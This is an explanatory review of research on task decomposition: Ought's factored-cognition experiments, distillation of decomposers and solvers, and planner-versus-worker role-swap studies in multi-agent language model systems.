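Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains the change partly by the size of the trees. Any interestingly complex task needed an extremely large tree. Oracles could stand in for whole branches, and an adversary could pick the branches where decomposition seemed most likely to fail, but an experiment with both is already close to evaluation. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. If experts or trained models can already produce good answers, nobody needs to reproduce their ability through decomposition. Ought's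 remaining reason was that, in training, a demonstration shows a model one way to do a task, whereas an evaluation can show it which of two attempts is better.

These are good reasons for a group that wants to supervise strong systems, but the new experiments provide less direct evidence about weak planners. In factored evaluation, the expert does the whole task by any method, and the weaker person divides only the checking into pieces. Even if this lets a weak judge reliably check a strong expert's work, a weak planner might still be unable to direct that expert.

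In the main design, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few to cover the whole review. Two experts who had read the review proposed different answers, and one of them was trying to deceive the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question started another round, in which a new judge chose between the experts' answers to it in the same way. The experts could make any argument they liked but couldn't misquote the review.

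By October 2019 more than 60 people were together spending over 150 hours a week on these experiments, but Ought said it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question, so Ought planned to give each piece to several people and have them vote. The trees of subquestions were still too large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments and 42 subquestions over more than two months without answering the original question.

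Ought had expected participants to develop good strategies through play and feedback, but they instead found tricks that suited music reviews and the rules of the game. Ought concluded that a few people, preferably with some background in probability and logic, needed to work on strategy for long stretches. One proposal was that the judge should always ask the experts how to compare the two answers, and then follow that procedure. This might help a weak judge, but the experts would then be choosing the decomposition.

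### Early attempts to automate the splitting

The October 2019 update also reports two attempts to use GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as the decomposer. One used Complex Web Questions, a dataset of questions such as which of the schools that Ernest Rutherford attended was founded last. The system broke each question into subquestions, looked them up on Google and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly. This figure measures the whole system, so the errors include failed searches and badly combined answers as well as bad splits.

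The other attempt used estimation problems, such as how many cells are in a certain tiny frog. A person might divide the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. GPT-2's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time, and it learned to produce them only after Ought put the examples into a very rigid format. Steps that differ from the human ones can still be right, since dividing the frog's mass by a cell's mass would work too. Ought called the results weak initial evidence that training language models to decompose might be promising.

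### Film reviews, one step at a time

For its next study, Ought (2020) simplified the evaluation task. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that the expert considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then argued for the claim using subclaims, each supported by short quotations. Another expert added quotations that might undermine the argument. Each judge saw only one step and never the whole review. Judges estimated either how likely a subclaim was to be true given the quotations, or how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were.

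The method accepted a claim only if judges found every step plausible. This helps catch false claims but also rejects some true ones. If judges pass 90% of sound steps, only about 66% of sound arguments with four independent steps are accepted.

The study collected 2,722 judgments. The experts wrote 51 claims, and the full analysis covers 49 of them (24 true and 25 false). Two of the comparisons below include all 51.

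| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The argument with subclaims, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These results look better than they should because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after it had seen the data. The judges disagreed widely, and other rules gave much worse results. One rule Ought tried required the 25th percentile of the judgments on each step to exceed 50%. Under this rule, the method accepted 9 of the 25 false claims and rejected 12 of the 24 true ones. The study also couldn't establish that adding subclaims was better than giving judges the quotations directly.

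In eight of the nine false claims that got through, the judges had failed to notice that evidence was missing. One of the claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. Its subclaims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread. Neither shows that the reviewer was excited about the politics, and the reviewer actually wanted people to see the film's artistic view of history. The opposing expert could respond only with quotations, so they could not point out the gap.

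Another false claim was that the characters in a film were high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The full review made clear that they were older, and mentioned that one had graduated from college, but these clues were too scattered to fit into a short rebuttal.

The method rejected twelve true claims, some for a similar reason. A critic may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, and no short quotation conveys the effect of the whole passage. This was a problem for six of the twelve claims. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of the rejections.

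The experts who divided up these arguments knew the whole review, while the judges who carried out the steps knew almost nothing. The study therefore tested a well-informed decomposer with weak workers, which is the reverse of what the safety proposals need. Even so, the experts made a discouraging number of mistakes on arguments of about four steps, especially since they had chosen claims to suit arguments of that size.

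### Repairing a decomposition

In Ought's later work, the people who designed the decompositions had much better conditions. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers at Ought improved a program that answers questions about scientific papers. They started with a simple decomposition, ran it on papers for which they had the correct answers, and used a tool that displays every intermediate step to find where it failed. They then fixed that step and tried again.

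In the original program, a small model picked the paragraph that seemed most relevant, and then text-davinci-002, an OpenAI language model, answered from that paragraph. Three of the tasks below concern clinical trial reports in general, two concern placebos in particular, and the last uses questions from QASPER, a dataset of questions about language processing papers. All the scores come from papers set aside for testing.

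| Task | Answers tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the trial used a placebo | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Identify the experiments in the paper | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Identify the groups being compared | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Report how well participants kept to the treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions from QASPER | 100 | 38% | 69% |

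The placebo task shows how the repairs worked. The original program had wrongly reported that 14 trials used no placebo, and each time its first step had missed the clearest passage. The developers added two new lines of reasoning. One followed their own approach of listing the groups in the trial and asking whether any had received a placebo. The other asked about each paragraph separately and combined the answers, and it produced almost all of the improvement. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94%, so the task hadn't needed an elaborate decomposition. But the same search described the placebo correctly in only 10% of cases, compared with 65% for the finished program.

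Reppert and colleagues separated the sources of error on the question of how well participants kept to their treatment. When they supplied the correct paragraphs by hand, accuracy rose from 53% to 77%. About half of the errors therefore came from failing to find the right text, and the rest came from the answering step. A better method of choosing paragraphs raised accuracy to 61%. Showing the model examples of good answers raised it to 70%, largely because the examples made clear how much detail an answer needed.

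Neither of these repairs divided the task further. Adding steps had mixed results. One extra step reread the selected paragraphs and discarded some, and another filled in missing context from earlier paragraphs. Each lowered the score on this question from 61% to 54%, though both helped with identifying the experiments. On QASPER, better selection raised the score from 38% to 55%, and examples raised it to 69%. The gains in the table thus come from both better splitting and better execution, and on several tasks execution contributed at least as much as splitting.

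The study is fairly good evidence that people can find the faulty part of a decomposition when they can see every step, which is encouraging for planners whose steps people can inspect. But the developers could check their results against the correct answers and try many versions. A planner given a new task has to get its plan right without either advantage.

### How much the failures count against decomposition

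Before anyone had played the relay, Rohin Shah predicted that ten minutes would be close to useless on one of the harder problems, because explaining a solution to someone else takes so long. He has also defended Ought's choice of tests, saying that Ought looked for tasks where success would support a case for safety, such as having people solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read. Failure would reveal little, because larger trees or some automation might still succeed.

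This defence is reasonable, but a failure can't be completely uninformative if a success would have been informative. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that factored cognition works in general, and that an ambitious experiment would succeed 20% of the time if factored cognition works and 2% of the time if it doesn't. A success would raise the probability that it works from 50% to 91%, while a failure would lower it only to 45%. Several independent failures would lower it further, but Ought's experiments shared many weaknesses, so they count for less than independent failures would.

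The defence also applies better to the textbook exercises than to the tasks Ought's participants did. An SAT question that takes one person ten minutes isn't especially hard, and Ought's stated aim at that stage was to solve simple problems reliably. The working conditions are a better excuse for those results. Participants had 90 seconds or ten minutes at a time, and most relay players returned too rarely to build up any skill. Nobody tested whether the same people could solve the same problems alone, or whether they could carry out a good plan if given one.

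Some of these difficulties matter less for AI systems, because a language model can read ten pages of notes in seconds and developers can give every copy the same strategy. Other difficulties could remain, since a model that sees only one step of an argument may also fail to notice that the evidence for another step is missing.

The contrast between the early experiments and *Iterated Decomposition* suggests that people split tasks better when they have time, feedback and a record of earlier attempts. It can't show how much better, because the tasks also changed and language models replaced people as the workers.

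## Is decomposing easier to learn than solving?

Ought's participants had to work out for themselves how to split each task. A small language model can instead learn from a stronger one through distillation, in which developers train the small model to reproduce the stronger model's outputs. If good splits are easier to copy than good solutions, a system could use a small decomposer and lose little performance.

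Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Divide-or-Conquer?*, ran the clearest direct test of this idea. They distilled each role separately, from the same teacher into the same student, and measured how each replacement affected the whole system. The teacher was GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and the students were Vicuna-13B and Mistral-7B, open models with 13 and 7 billion parameters. All of them predate reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. The scores are therefore out of date, but the comparison between the two roles is still of interest.

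### Two stages and two students

The decomposer reads the question and any passage that comes with it, then writes at most three subquestions. The solver receives the passage, the original question and the subquestions together. It answers the subquestions one by one, then answers the original question.

Wu and colleagues trained a student decomposer by fine-tuning Vicuna to write the same subquestions as GPT-3.5. They trained a student solver by giving Vicuna the subquestions and fine-tuning it to reproduce GPT-3.5's answers to them, followed by GPT-3.5's final answer.

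The tests used three datasets. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. DROP contains questions about a supplied passage, such as a report of an American football game, and answering them often requires counting or adding. Bamboogle has 125 hand-written questions, such as when the longest bridge in the world opened, that each combine two facts the solver must already know. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except that DROP's F1 score gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the right one.

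| Decomposer | Solver | GSM8K | DROP | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-3.5 | 20.3 | 46.5 | 49.6 |
| None | Vicuna | 9.4 | 26.7 | 33.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 | 54.4 |
| Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna | 28.1 | 21.3 | 32.8 |
| Vicuna | Vicuna | 28.5 | 20.9 | 29.6 |
| Distilled Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 | 52.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Distilled Vicuna | 49.0 | 13.4 | 31.2 |

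The four rows that test GPT-3.5 and untrained Vicuna in every combination of decomposer and solver show that the solver was clearly the bottleneck on all three benchmarks. On DROP, replacing Vicuna with GPT-3.5 as the decomposer adds 4.5 points on average, while replacing it as the solver adds 30.3. The gains are 0.9 and 35.7 points on GSM8K, and 4.4 and 20.4 on Bamboogle.

But the decomposer determined whether splitting the question was worthwhile. On DROP, GPT-3.5 gained 9.2 points over answering in a single stage when it wrote its own subquestions, but only 0.6 points when untrained Vicuna wrote them. For a question about how many field goals both teams kicked in the first half, GPT-3.5 wrote subquestions about each team's number and then the sum. Vicuna wrote subquestions about which teams had played, what the scores were and who was ahead at the end.

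Distillation recovered 8.1 of the 8.6 points that the untrained decomposer had lost. Each training run took less than twelve hours on eight A100 GPUs, which is little computation for language model training.

Most of the much larger gain on GSM8K probably comes from getting the model to write out its working, rather than from the splitting itself. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) reports that a version of GPT-3.5 scored 26.8% on the same dataset when it answered directly and 67.4% when asked to think step by step. The single-stage score of 20.3% therefore looks like that of a model that didn't write out its working. Subquestions make it do so, and even Vicuna's rather poor ones may be enough.

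The solver was also given the original question and the passage, so it could still answer correctly when the subquestions were bad. This may be why Vicuna's subquestions left GPT-3.5 at its single-stage score on DROP rather than below it. A worker given only "Which team had the lead at the end?" could not have worked out the number of field goals. The safety proposals would limit workers' context in this way, so a weak decomposer could do more harm there.

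### A weak decomposer with a stronger solver

Wu and colleagues also tested the decomposers with GPT-4 as the solver, using smaller samples for at least GSM8K. Using untrained Vicuna instead of GPT-3.5 as the decomposer lowered scores by 9.0 points on GSM8K and 12.1 on DROP when GPT-3.5 was the solver. With GPT-4 as the solver, the same change lowered the GSM8K score by 2.0 points and raised the DROP score by 1.8. When the decomposers' instructions included one worked example, GPT-4 scored 91.5% on GSM8K with either decomposer.

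A weak decomposer did more damage with GPT-3.5 as the solver than with Vicuna, but almost none with GPT-4. This complicates a pattern that Wu and colleagues drew from their main results, that a weak decomposer does more damage when the solver is more powerful. One explanation is that GPT-4 could divide the questions without help and ignored poor suggestions. Wu and colleagues don't give a score for GPT-4 without a decomposer, so it is hard to say whether the subquestions helped it.

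### How badly did the distilled solver do?

The solver's score on DROP fell from 21.3 before distillation to 13.4 after it. Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, solving requires a lot of world knowledge, which a small model can't learn from a few demonstrations. Second, the training text included answers to subquestions, so the solver sometimes gave one of those as its final answer.

An appendix to the same paper shows that the format of the training text explains most of the damage on DROP. When Wu and colleagues trained the solver to give only the final answer, its DROP score rose from 13.4 to 53.2, only 2.6 points below the teacher's. The same change lowered its GSM8K score from 49.0 to 5.5, presumably because the solver could no longer write out its calculations.

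With the better format for each dataset, the distilled solver lost 2.6 points on DROP and 16.2 on GSM8K against the teacher. The distilled decomposer lost 0.5 on DROP and gained 1.9 on GSM8K. Decomposing was still easier to copy than solving, but the difference on DROP was small.

The order reversed on DROP when the students could also learn from the dataset's correct answers. Wu and colleagues trained the decomposer only on subquestions that had led GPT-3.5 to the correct answer, and it scored 58.0 with GPT-3.5 as the solver. A Vicuna solver trained directly on the correct answers scored 72.6 with GPT-3.5's subquestions and 72.3 with no subquestions. A developer who had such answers for DROP would do better to train the solver and leave out the decomposer. On GSM8K, where the decomposer reached 67.8 and the best solver 51.6, the developer would do better to train the decomposer instead.

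World knowledge also can't explain much of the difference on two of the datasets, because DROP supplies the text that contains the answer and school mathematics requires few facts. The explanation fits Bamboogle better. The distilled solver scored slightly below untrained Vicuna on that dataset, which is expected if learning the answers to some questions doesn't teach the model the facts needed for others.

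### Easy to imitate, hard to acquire

Wu and colleagues suggest that decomposition is "easy to distill but difficult to acquire", which would explain why a small model can learn it in a few hours but didn't learn it during its original training. They think a large model learns how to divide questions from vast amounts of text, and that because the skill is fairly abstract, a small model can then learn it from a few demonstrations. They compare it to a theorem of physics, which is much harder to discover from observations than to learn in class.

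This account makes sense of the results for Vicuna on DROP. It would also matter for the safety proposals, because a weak planner could then borrow some of a strong model's planning ability without becoming as capable in other ways. In one test, Wu and colleagues made a trained decomposer answer its own subquestions. It got 6.0% right on GSM8K, while untrained Vicuna got 28.4% right with the same subquestions. So a model can be good at splitting and very poor at solving. (Some of the drop may only mean that the model had become used to writing questions and no longer followed other instructions well.)

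The evidence that decomposing is hard to learn is weaker. On Bamboogle, GPT-3.5 scored 56.8% with subquestions from a Mistral-7B that hadn't been trained to decompose, and 54.4% with its own. The difference is three questions, so Mistral may not have been the better decomposer, but it didn't need a teacher model for questions this simple. A proper test would compare a small model distilled from a teacher with one that learns to decompose from success and failure alone. Later work on training orchestrators by reinforcement learning comes closer to this.

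The skill that Vicuna imitated was also a narrow one. Three features of the experiment made it easier than most planning:

- The decomposer wrote at most three subquestions. On a sample from DROP, this limit gave GPT-3.5 a score of 59.9, compared with 56.6 when there was no limit, so longer lists made the results worse even with the teacher writing them.
- It never had to revise a plan. Wu and colleagues tried a version in which GPT-3.5 chose each subquestion after seeing the previous answer, and this scored slightly lower on both GSM8K and Bamboogle while using two to four times as many tokens.
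- On DROP it could read the whole passage before it wrote anything, so it knew what information was available.

The replanning result shows only that these tasks didn't need replanning. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a system that only follows its initial plan may continue down a wrong path after the plan's assumptions have failed. Planners that revise their plans as results come in, such as Anthropic's lead agent, need a skill that none of Wu's students learned.

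Wu and colleagues also report that the decomposer generalises well, because a student trained on one dataset did almost as well as the teacher on the other. The transfer looks weaker when compared with an untrained student. A decomposer trained on GSM8K scored 51.1 on DROP, which closes less than half the gap between untrained Vicuna and the teacher. One trained on DROP scored 63.2 on GSM8K, barely above untrained Vicuna's 62.9. The solvers transferred far worse. With GPT-3.5's subquestions, they scored 8.0 on DROP and 11.3 on GSM8K, well below untrained Vicuna on both.

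### Other students that learned to decompose

Several other groups trained small decomposers at about the same time, but most didn't train a solver for comparison. In Xu and colleagues' system, a planner lists every step before any tool runs, with placeholders for results it doesn't have yet. Tools such as a Wikipedia search then fill in the placeholders, and a solver writes the answer. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write 4,000 plans, then fine-tuned Alpaca 7B, a small instruction-tuned model, on the roughly 2,000 that led to correct answers.

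The resulting planner did about as well as GPT-3.5 on three sets of general knowledge questions. But planning contributed little on these datasets, so matching GPT-3.5's plans would have been easy. In the main experiments, where GPT-3.5 filled every role, the system scored 42.4% on one of the datasets (HotpotQA), against 41.6% for the same model reasoning step by step without tools. On another (TriviaQA), it scored 66.6%, against 80.6% when the model answered directly.

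Xu and colleagues also describe a task their planner couldn't handle sensibly. The task was to put a vase in a safe, in a room with more than twenty drawers, shelves and cabinets. A planner that can't look around before it plans has to list every place the vase might be. This difficulty comes from missing information, so a better teacher wouldn't remove it.

Juneja, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Small Language Models Fine-tuned to Coordinate Larger Language Models Improve Complex Reasoning*, trained a decomposer that could outperform GPT-3.5, the model it first learned from. They fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, an open model, on 7,000 decompositions by GPT-3.5, then used reinforcement learning with rewards that included whether the solver's final answer was right. The decomposer also saw the solver's first attempt at the problem, so it could aim its subquestions at the mistakes. On AQuA, a set of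 multiple-choice algebra problems, GPT-3.5 scored 41.6% by itself, 45.4% with a GPT-3.5 decomposer that hadn't been fine-tuned, and 54.5% with the fine-tuned LLaMA-13B. The score fell only to 53.2% when the LLaMA decomposer couldn't see the first attempt.

These results show that training for the role can matter more than size, but they don't show that decomposing is easier to learn than solving. Juneja and colleagues call fine-tuning the decomposer "much more powerful" than fine-tuning the solver, but their solver, LLaMA-13B, scored only 17.7% on AQuA without fine-tuning, 19.4% after its own fine-tuning and 22.0% with the fine-tuned decomposer. AQuA's questions have five options, so all three scores are close to the 20% expected from random guessing.

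It is also unclear how much solving their decomposer did. GPT-3.5 was given the correct solution when it wrote the training examples. One problem is to find the probability that four boots picked from fifteen include none of the three that belong to Jake. A subquestion in the training data mentions "one of the 12 boots not owned by Jake", so the first step of the solution, subtracting 3 from 15, is already done. A student model that learns to write subquestions like this has learned some math as well as how to divide a problem.

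The decomposer in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) instead splits a finished but possibly faulty program into smaller functions, so that people can find the mistakes more easily. The full method, which runs on GPT-4 and draws on records of people repairing programs, raised the share of programs that non-experts could repair from 30.0% to 63.3%. Wen and colleagues then distilled the method into Code-LLaMA-13B. The distilled model's decompositions beat those of an untrained GPT-4, but AI systems judged that comparison, and nobody tested the distilled model's decompositions with people. One of the judges was a ranking model that had correctly predicted which of two decompositions would help people more in 78.1% of cases.

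Other developers have distilled the solver. *TURA* (2025) describes a search system that uses DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, to generate examples of carrying out subtasks with tools. Because DeepSeek-V3 is too slow for live searches, the developers train much smaller Qwen3 models on the correct and efficient examples. Calling the right tool for a narrow subtask may require little of the knowledge that Wu and colleagues thought would be hard to compress. Shridhar, Stolfo and Sachan (2022), in *Distilling Reasoning Capabilities into Smaller Language Models*, had earlier distilled both roles into a pair of small models, and found cases where a GPT-2 model outperformed one ten times its size.

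### What has changed with reasoning models

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have fully repeated Wu and colleagues' comparison using reasoning models. One reason may be that the question became less pressing for developers. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) notes that many divide-and-conquer methods predate reasoning models, which can often split a problem and solve the parts without a separate decomposer.

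The nearest modern test covers only the decomposing half of the comparison. In *Distilling Reasoning Without Knowledge*, Kietkajornrit, Tarifi and Asgharbeygi (2026) used GPT-5.2 to write plans for 1,596 questions and trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to imitate them. Each plan lists the facts to look up and the calculations to make, but contains no answers. For a question about how long Elon Musk has been chief executive of X Corp., GPT-5.2's plan was to check who holds the post before looking up any dates. Without this check, a plan could lead to a precise answer to a question with a false premise.

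Kietkajornrit and colleagues tested the student, a trained Qwen3-8B, on SEAL-0, a set of 111 questions selected because strong models fail on them. An untrained Qwen3-8B did all the work after planning. The system answered seven questions correctly (6.3%) when an untrained Qwen3-8B wrote the plans and twelve (10.8%) when the student did, a difference that could be due to chance. Letting the untrained planner reason before it wrote a plan lowered the score to 3.6%, so reasoning didn't replace the training. They didn't test GPT-5.2 as the planner, so the results don't show how much of its skill the student learned. They also didn't distil a solver for comparison.

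Other recent work supports the idea that a few thousand examples can teach a model to split problems. In *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (2026), a model initially did better at competition mathematics with ordinary step-by-step reasoning than by dividing the problem. After training on 3,000 problems, each with a larger model's solutions of both kinds, it did better by dividing. The advantage was small, and the same model both divided and solved the problems, so some of the improvement may have come from better solving.

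The evidence for tool use is less favourable. According to *D-CORE* (2026), Qwen3-8B decomposes tool-use tasks best when given worked examples or a correct sequence of actions, which developers often lack for complex real tasks. Models fine-tuned in the standard way also often did worse on unfamiliar tasks than open models without that specialised training, so a decomposer trained on one kind of work may not plan well for another.

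Imitation also seems to have a limit when the student has to replace the whole system instead of only its decomposer. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested this with Qwen3-1.7B, much as Christiano and colleagues had trained one model to stand in for a tree of subquestions. The teacher was a branching system that made between 3 and 85 model calls per problem. Its accuracy rose almost every time it was allowed more calls, but the student trained to imitate it showed no clear improvement. Using more examples, training for longer and training more of the student's parameters all failed to close the gap. A student may therefore learn to copy how its teacher divides a problem but still need the separate calls to solve it.

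## Which matters more in agent systems, a strong planner or strong workers?

The decomposers that Wu and colleagues trained wrote at most three subquestions and never had to react to an answer. In an agent system, the workers may search the web, edit files or make bookings, and the planner may have to revise its plan based on the results. Several groups have run role-swap experiments on such systems and disagree about which role matters more.

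If we subtract the worker effect from the planner effect, WW and SS cancel and leave SW − WS. The planner therefore matters more if a strong planner with weak workers beats a weak planner with strong workers. We still need WW and SS to measure the loss in capability.

### Two mixed teams, opposite results

Dong and colleagues tested 23 planner-executor pairs on 84 everyday tasks involving bank accounts, Slack messages, travel, and office calendars and email. One task is to pay a bill described in a file, and another is to book a hotel if its rating is above 4. A program checks whether the system did what the user asked. The benchmark's main purpose is to study attacks on agents, but each result below is an average over five runs without any attack.

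| Planner | Tasks completed with each executor (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 68.1; GPT-5-mini 69.4; GPT-5-nano 72.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini 70.2; GPT-5-nano 71.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini 48.7; GPT-5-nano 57.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro 64.2; 2.5 Flash 69.0; 2.0 Flash 48.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash 64.4; 2.0 Flash 40.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash 33.8; 2.0 Flash 29.6 |
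| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 80.6; Sonnet 3.7 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 84.9; Sonnet 3.7 79.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 79.0; V3 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 78.1; V3 76.2 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that a weak planner does more damage than a weak executor. The system completed only about 30% of the tasks with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the planner, even with a better executor. It completed nearly 50% with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the executor and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner. The comparison slightly favors planners, because the strong planner was Gemini 2.5 Pro and the strong executor was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

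Three pairs of models ran in all four combinations, so we can calculate both effects for them:

| Weaker and stronger model | WW | SW | WS | SS | Planner effect | Worker effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash | 29.6 | 40.8 | 33.8 | 64.4 | +20.9 | +13.9 | +19.3 |
| GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini | 57.7 | 71.8 | 48.7 | 70.2 | +17.8 | −5.3 | +7.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 76.2 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 79.0 | −0.2 | +3.0 | +2.0 |

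The planner clearly mattered more for the GPT pair, where the two mixed teams were 23 points apart. For the Gemini pair they were only 7 points apart, which could be due to chance if the margins Dong and colleagues report are standard errors, as their text says. For the DeepSeek pair, neither role made much difference. All five runs used the same 84 tasks, so the margins don't account for chance in the choice of tasks.

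Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found the opposite on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark that requires finding information across many web pages. In teams of one orchestrator and several workers, a weak orchestrator with strong workers beat a strong orchestrator with weak workers. This held for all three pairs of strong and weak models, each from a different company: GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

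With the Claude models, the weak orchestrator did better than even a strong one. Sonnet 3.7 directing Sonnet 4.5 scored 42%, while an all-Sonnet 4.5 team scored 32%. This surprising result may be partly luck, because Kim and colleagues used 50 to 100 questions per configuration on this benchmark, which gives such a difference a standard error of roughly 7 to 10 points. The comparison between the two mixed teams favoured strong workers for all three companies' models, which is somewhat better evidence, but that would happen by chance one time in eight if the two teams were equally good.

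A weak orchestrator usually did hurt performance. With the OpenAI and Google models, mixed teams did worse than all-strong ones. Among 13 mixed configurations, some combining models from different companies, those with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than the matching all-strong teams. That average includes teams with weak workers, so it doesn't measure the effect of a weak orchestrator alone.

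Both studies used GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the weak models. These models did a lot of harm as planners for everyday office tasks, but for web research they did less harm as orchestrators than as workers. The difference in results therefore probably comes from the tasks and the way the systems divide the work.

### How much does a weak planner cost?

On the office tasks, a weak planner lowered scores more when the executor was stronger. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with 2.0 Flash as the planner lowered the score by 11 points when the executor was 2.0 Flash and by 31 points when it was 2.5 Flash. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano as the planner lowered the score by 14 points when the executor was GPT-5-nano and by 22 points when it was GPT-5-mini.

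The formula S = d × qⁿ also predicts that the absolute loss from a weak planner rises as workers improve, but that the proportional loss stays constant. In these results the proportional loss rose too. The weak Gemini planner had 72% as many successes as the strong planner when paired with the weak executor, but only 53% as many with the strong one. For the GPT models, the figures were 80% and 69%. One possible reason is that a good executor can make use of a good plan but can't accomplish much with a bad one. However, the uncertainty is large enough that the proportional loss may have been constant.

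But among the GPT-5 planners, the score fell sharply only with GPT-5-nano. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored within a point of each other as planners with both of the executors they shared. The three Claude planners also scored similarly, between 77% and 80%, with Sonnet 3.7 as the executor. Planners for tasks like these seem to need a certain level of ability, beyond which further improvement adds little.

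This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a weak planner, since the planner only has to be good enough for the task. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer small models may well be above the level these tasks require. Harder tasks would presumably require a stronger planner.

### What the workers have to do

Dong and colleagues' executor has a narrow job because the plan already names the tool and inputs for each step. The planner can inspect the environment before it writes the plan, while the executor is told to carry out the steps in exactly the given order, with those inputs. To pay the December bill, for example, the planner could look up the amount and recipient, leaving the executor to make a single transfer. A fairly weak model can copy the amount into a payment tool, and even a strong one will copy a wrong amount if it follows its instructions.

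In Kim and colleagues' system, each worker runs its own loop of reasoning and tool calls, and the orchestrator coordinates the workers over several rounds. A worker searching the web has to choose queries, decide which pages to trust and notice when it hasn't found the answer. The formula suggests that workers matter more when they have more steps to get right, so this difference could explain why strong workers were so valuable, though Kim and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

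Workers matter even more when they control what the rest of the system can read. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan et al., 2025) studies systems in which a small model, the compressor, summarizes a long document with a question in mind. A larger model, the predictor, then answers the question from the summary alone. On LongHealth, a set of questions about fictional patients' medical records, increasing the compressor from about 1 billion to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy by 60%, while increasing the predictor from 70 billion to 405 billion raised it by at most 12%. On questions about financial documents, the larger predictor raised accuracy by at most 1%.

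These comparisons start at different model sizes, with a very small compressor and an already large predictor. Gains from a larger predictor levelled off between 8 and 70 billion parameters. He and colleagues' result therefore supports improving the workers once the predictor that uses their reports is good enough, but it provides less evidence about systems with a weak predictor.

The predictor can't make up for a bad summary, because it gets all its facts about the document from the compressor. When the compressor was at fault, its summary contained a wrong answer in 36% of cases, contained no answer in 33%, and left out some necessary facts in 30%.

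He and colleagues also measured how much a summary reveals about its document without asking the predictor anything. For a summary z of document x, they estimate

information ≈ average of log [ p(z | x) / average over x′ of p(z | x′) ]

where p(z | x) is the probability that a model would write z after reading x, and x′ ranges over all the documents in the sample. A summary such as "the patient received treatment" is about equally likely for every patient, so the ratio is close to 1 and its logarithm close to 0. A summary that gives the drug, dose and date is much more likely for the right patient than for the others, so it scores highly. By this measure, a Qwen2.5 compressor with 7 billion parameters conveyed 5.5 times as much information per token as one with 1.5 billion, and its summaries were less than a quarter as long.

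Better compressors also help only up to a point. On the financial documents, the summaries stopped gaining information once the compressors reached about 3 billion parameters. He and colleagues also built a simplified research system in which one predictor combined reports from several compressors. With 3-billion-parameter compressors, the system reached 99% of a frontier model's accuracy at 26% of the cost in paid model calls.

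These gains from better compressors don't show that planning is unimportant, because the main experiments involve no planning. The question is given, and the compressor and predictor always do the same two jobs. The predictor does only the last part of an orchestrator's work, turning the workers' reports into an answer.

The finding still fits the earlier role-swap result on FinanceBench, where a larger model helped only as the worker. A better plan doesn't help much if the worker misses the right figures in a long report.

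### Are these systems limited by their planners?

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* makes one of the strongest claims for the importance of the planner, concluding that multi-agent systems are "planner-limited rather than executor-limited". The experiments used Qwen3 models in a system with one orchestrator and three workers, one to search the web, one to write and run code, and one to read files. The researchers could turn "thinking", the written reasoning a model produces before it acts, on or off separately for the orchestrator and the workers.

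The claim rests mainly on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that often require web searches, attached files and calculations. These are the percentages answered correctly with an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator:

| Orchestrator | 1.7B workers | 8B workers | 32B workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without thinking | 7.9 | 12.7 | 13.3 |
| With thinking | 23.0 | 23.0 | 23.6 |

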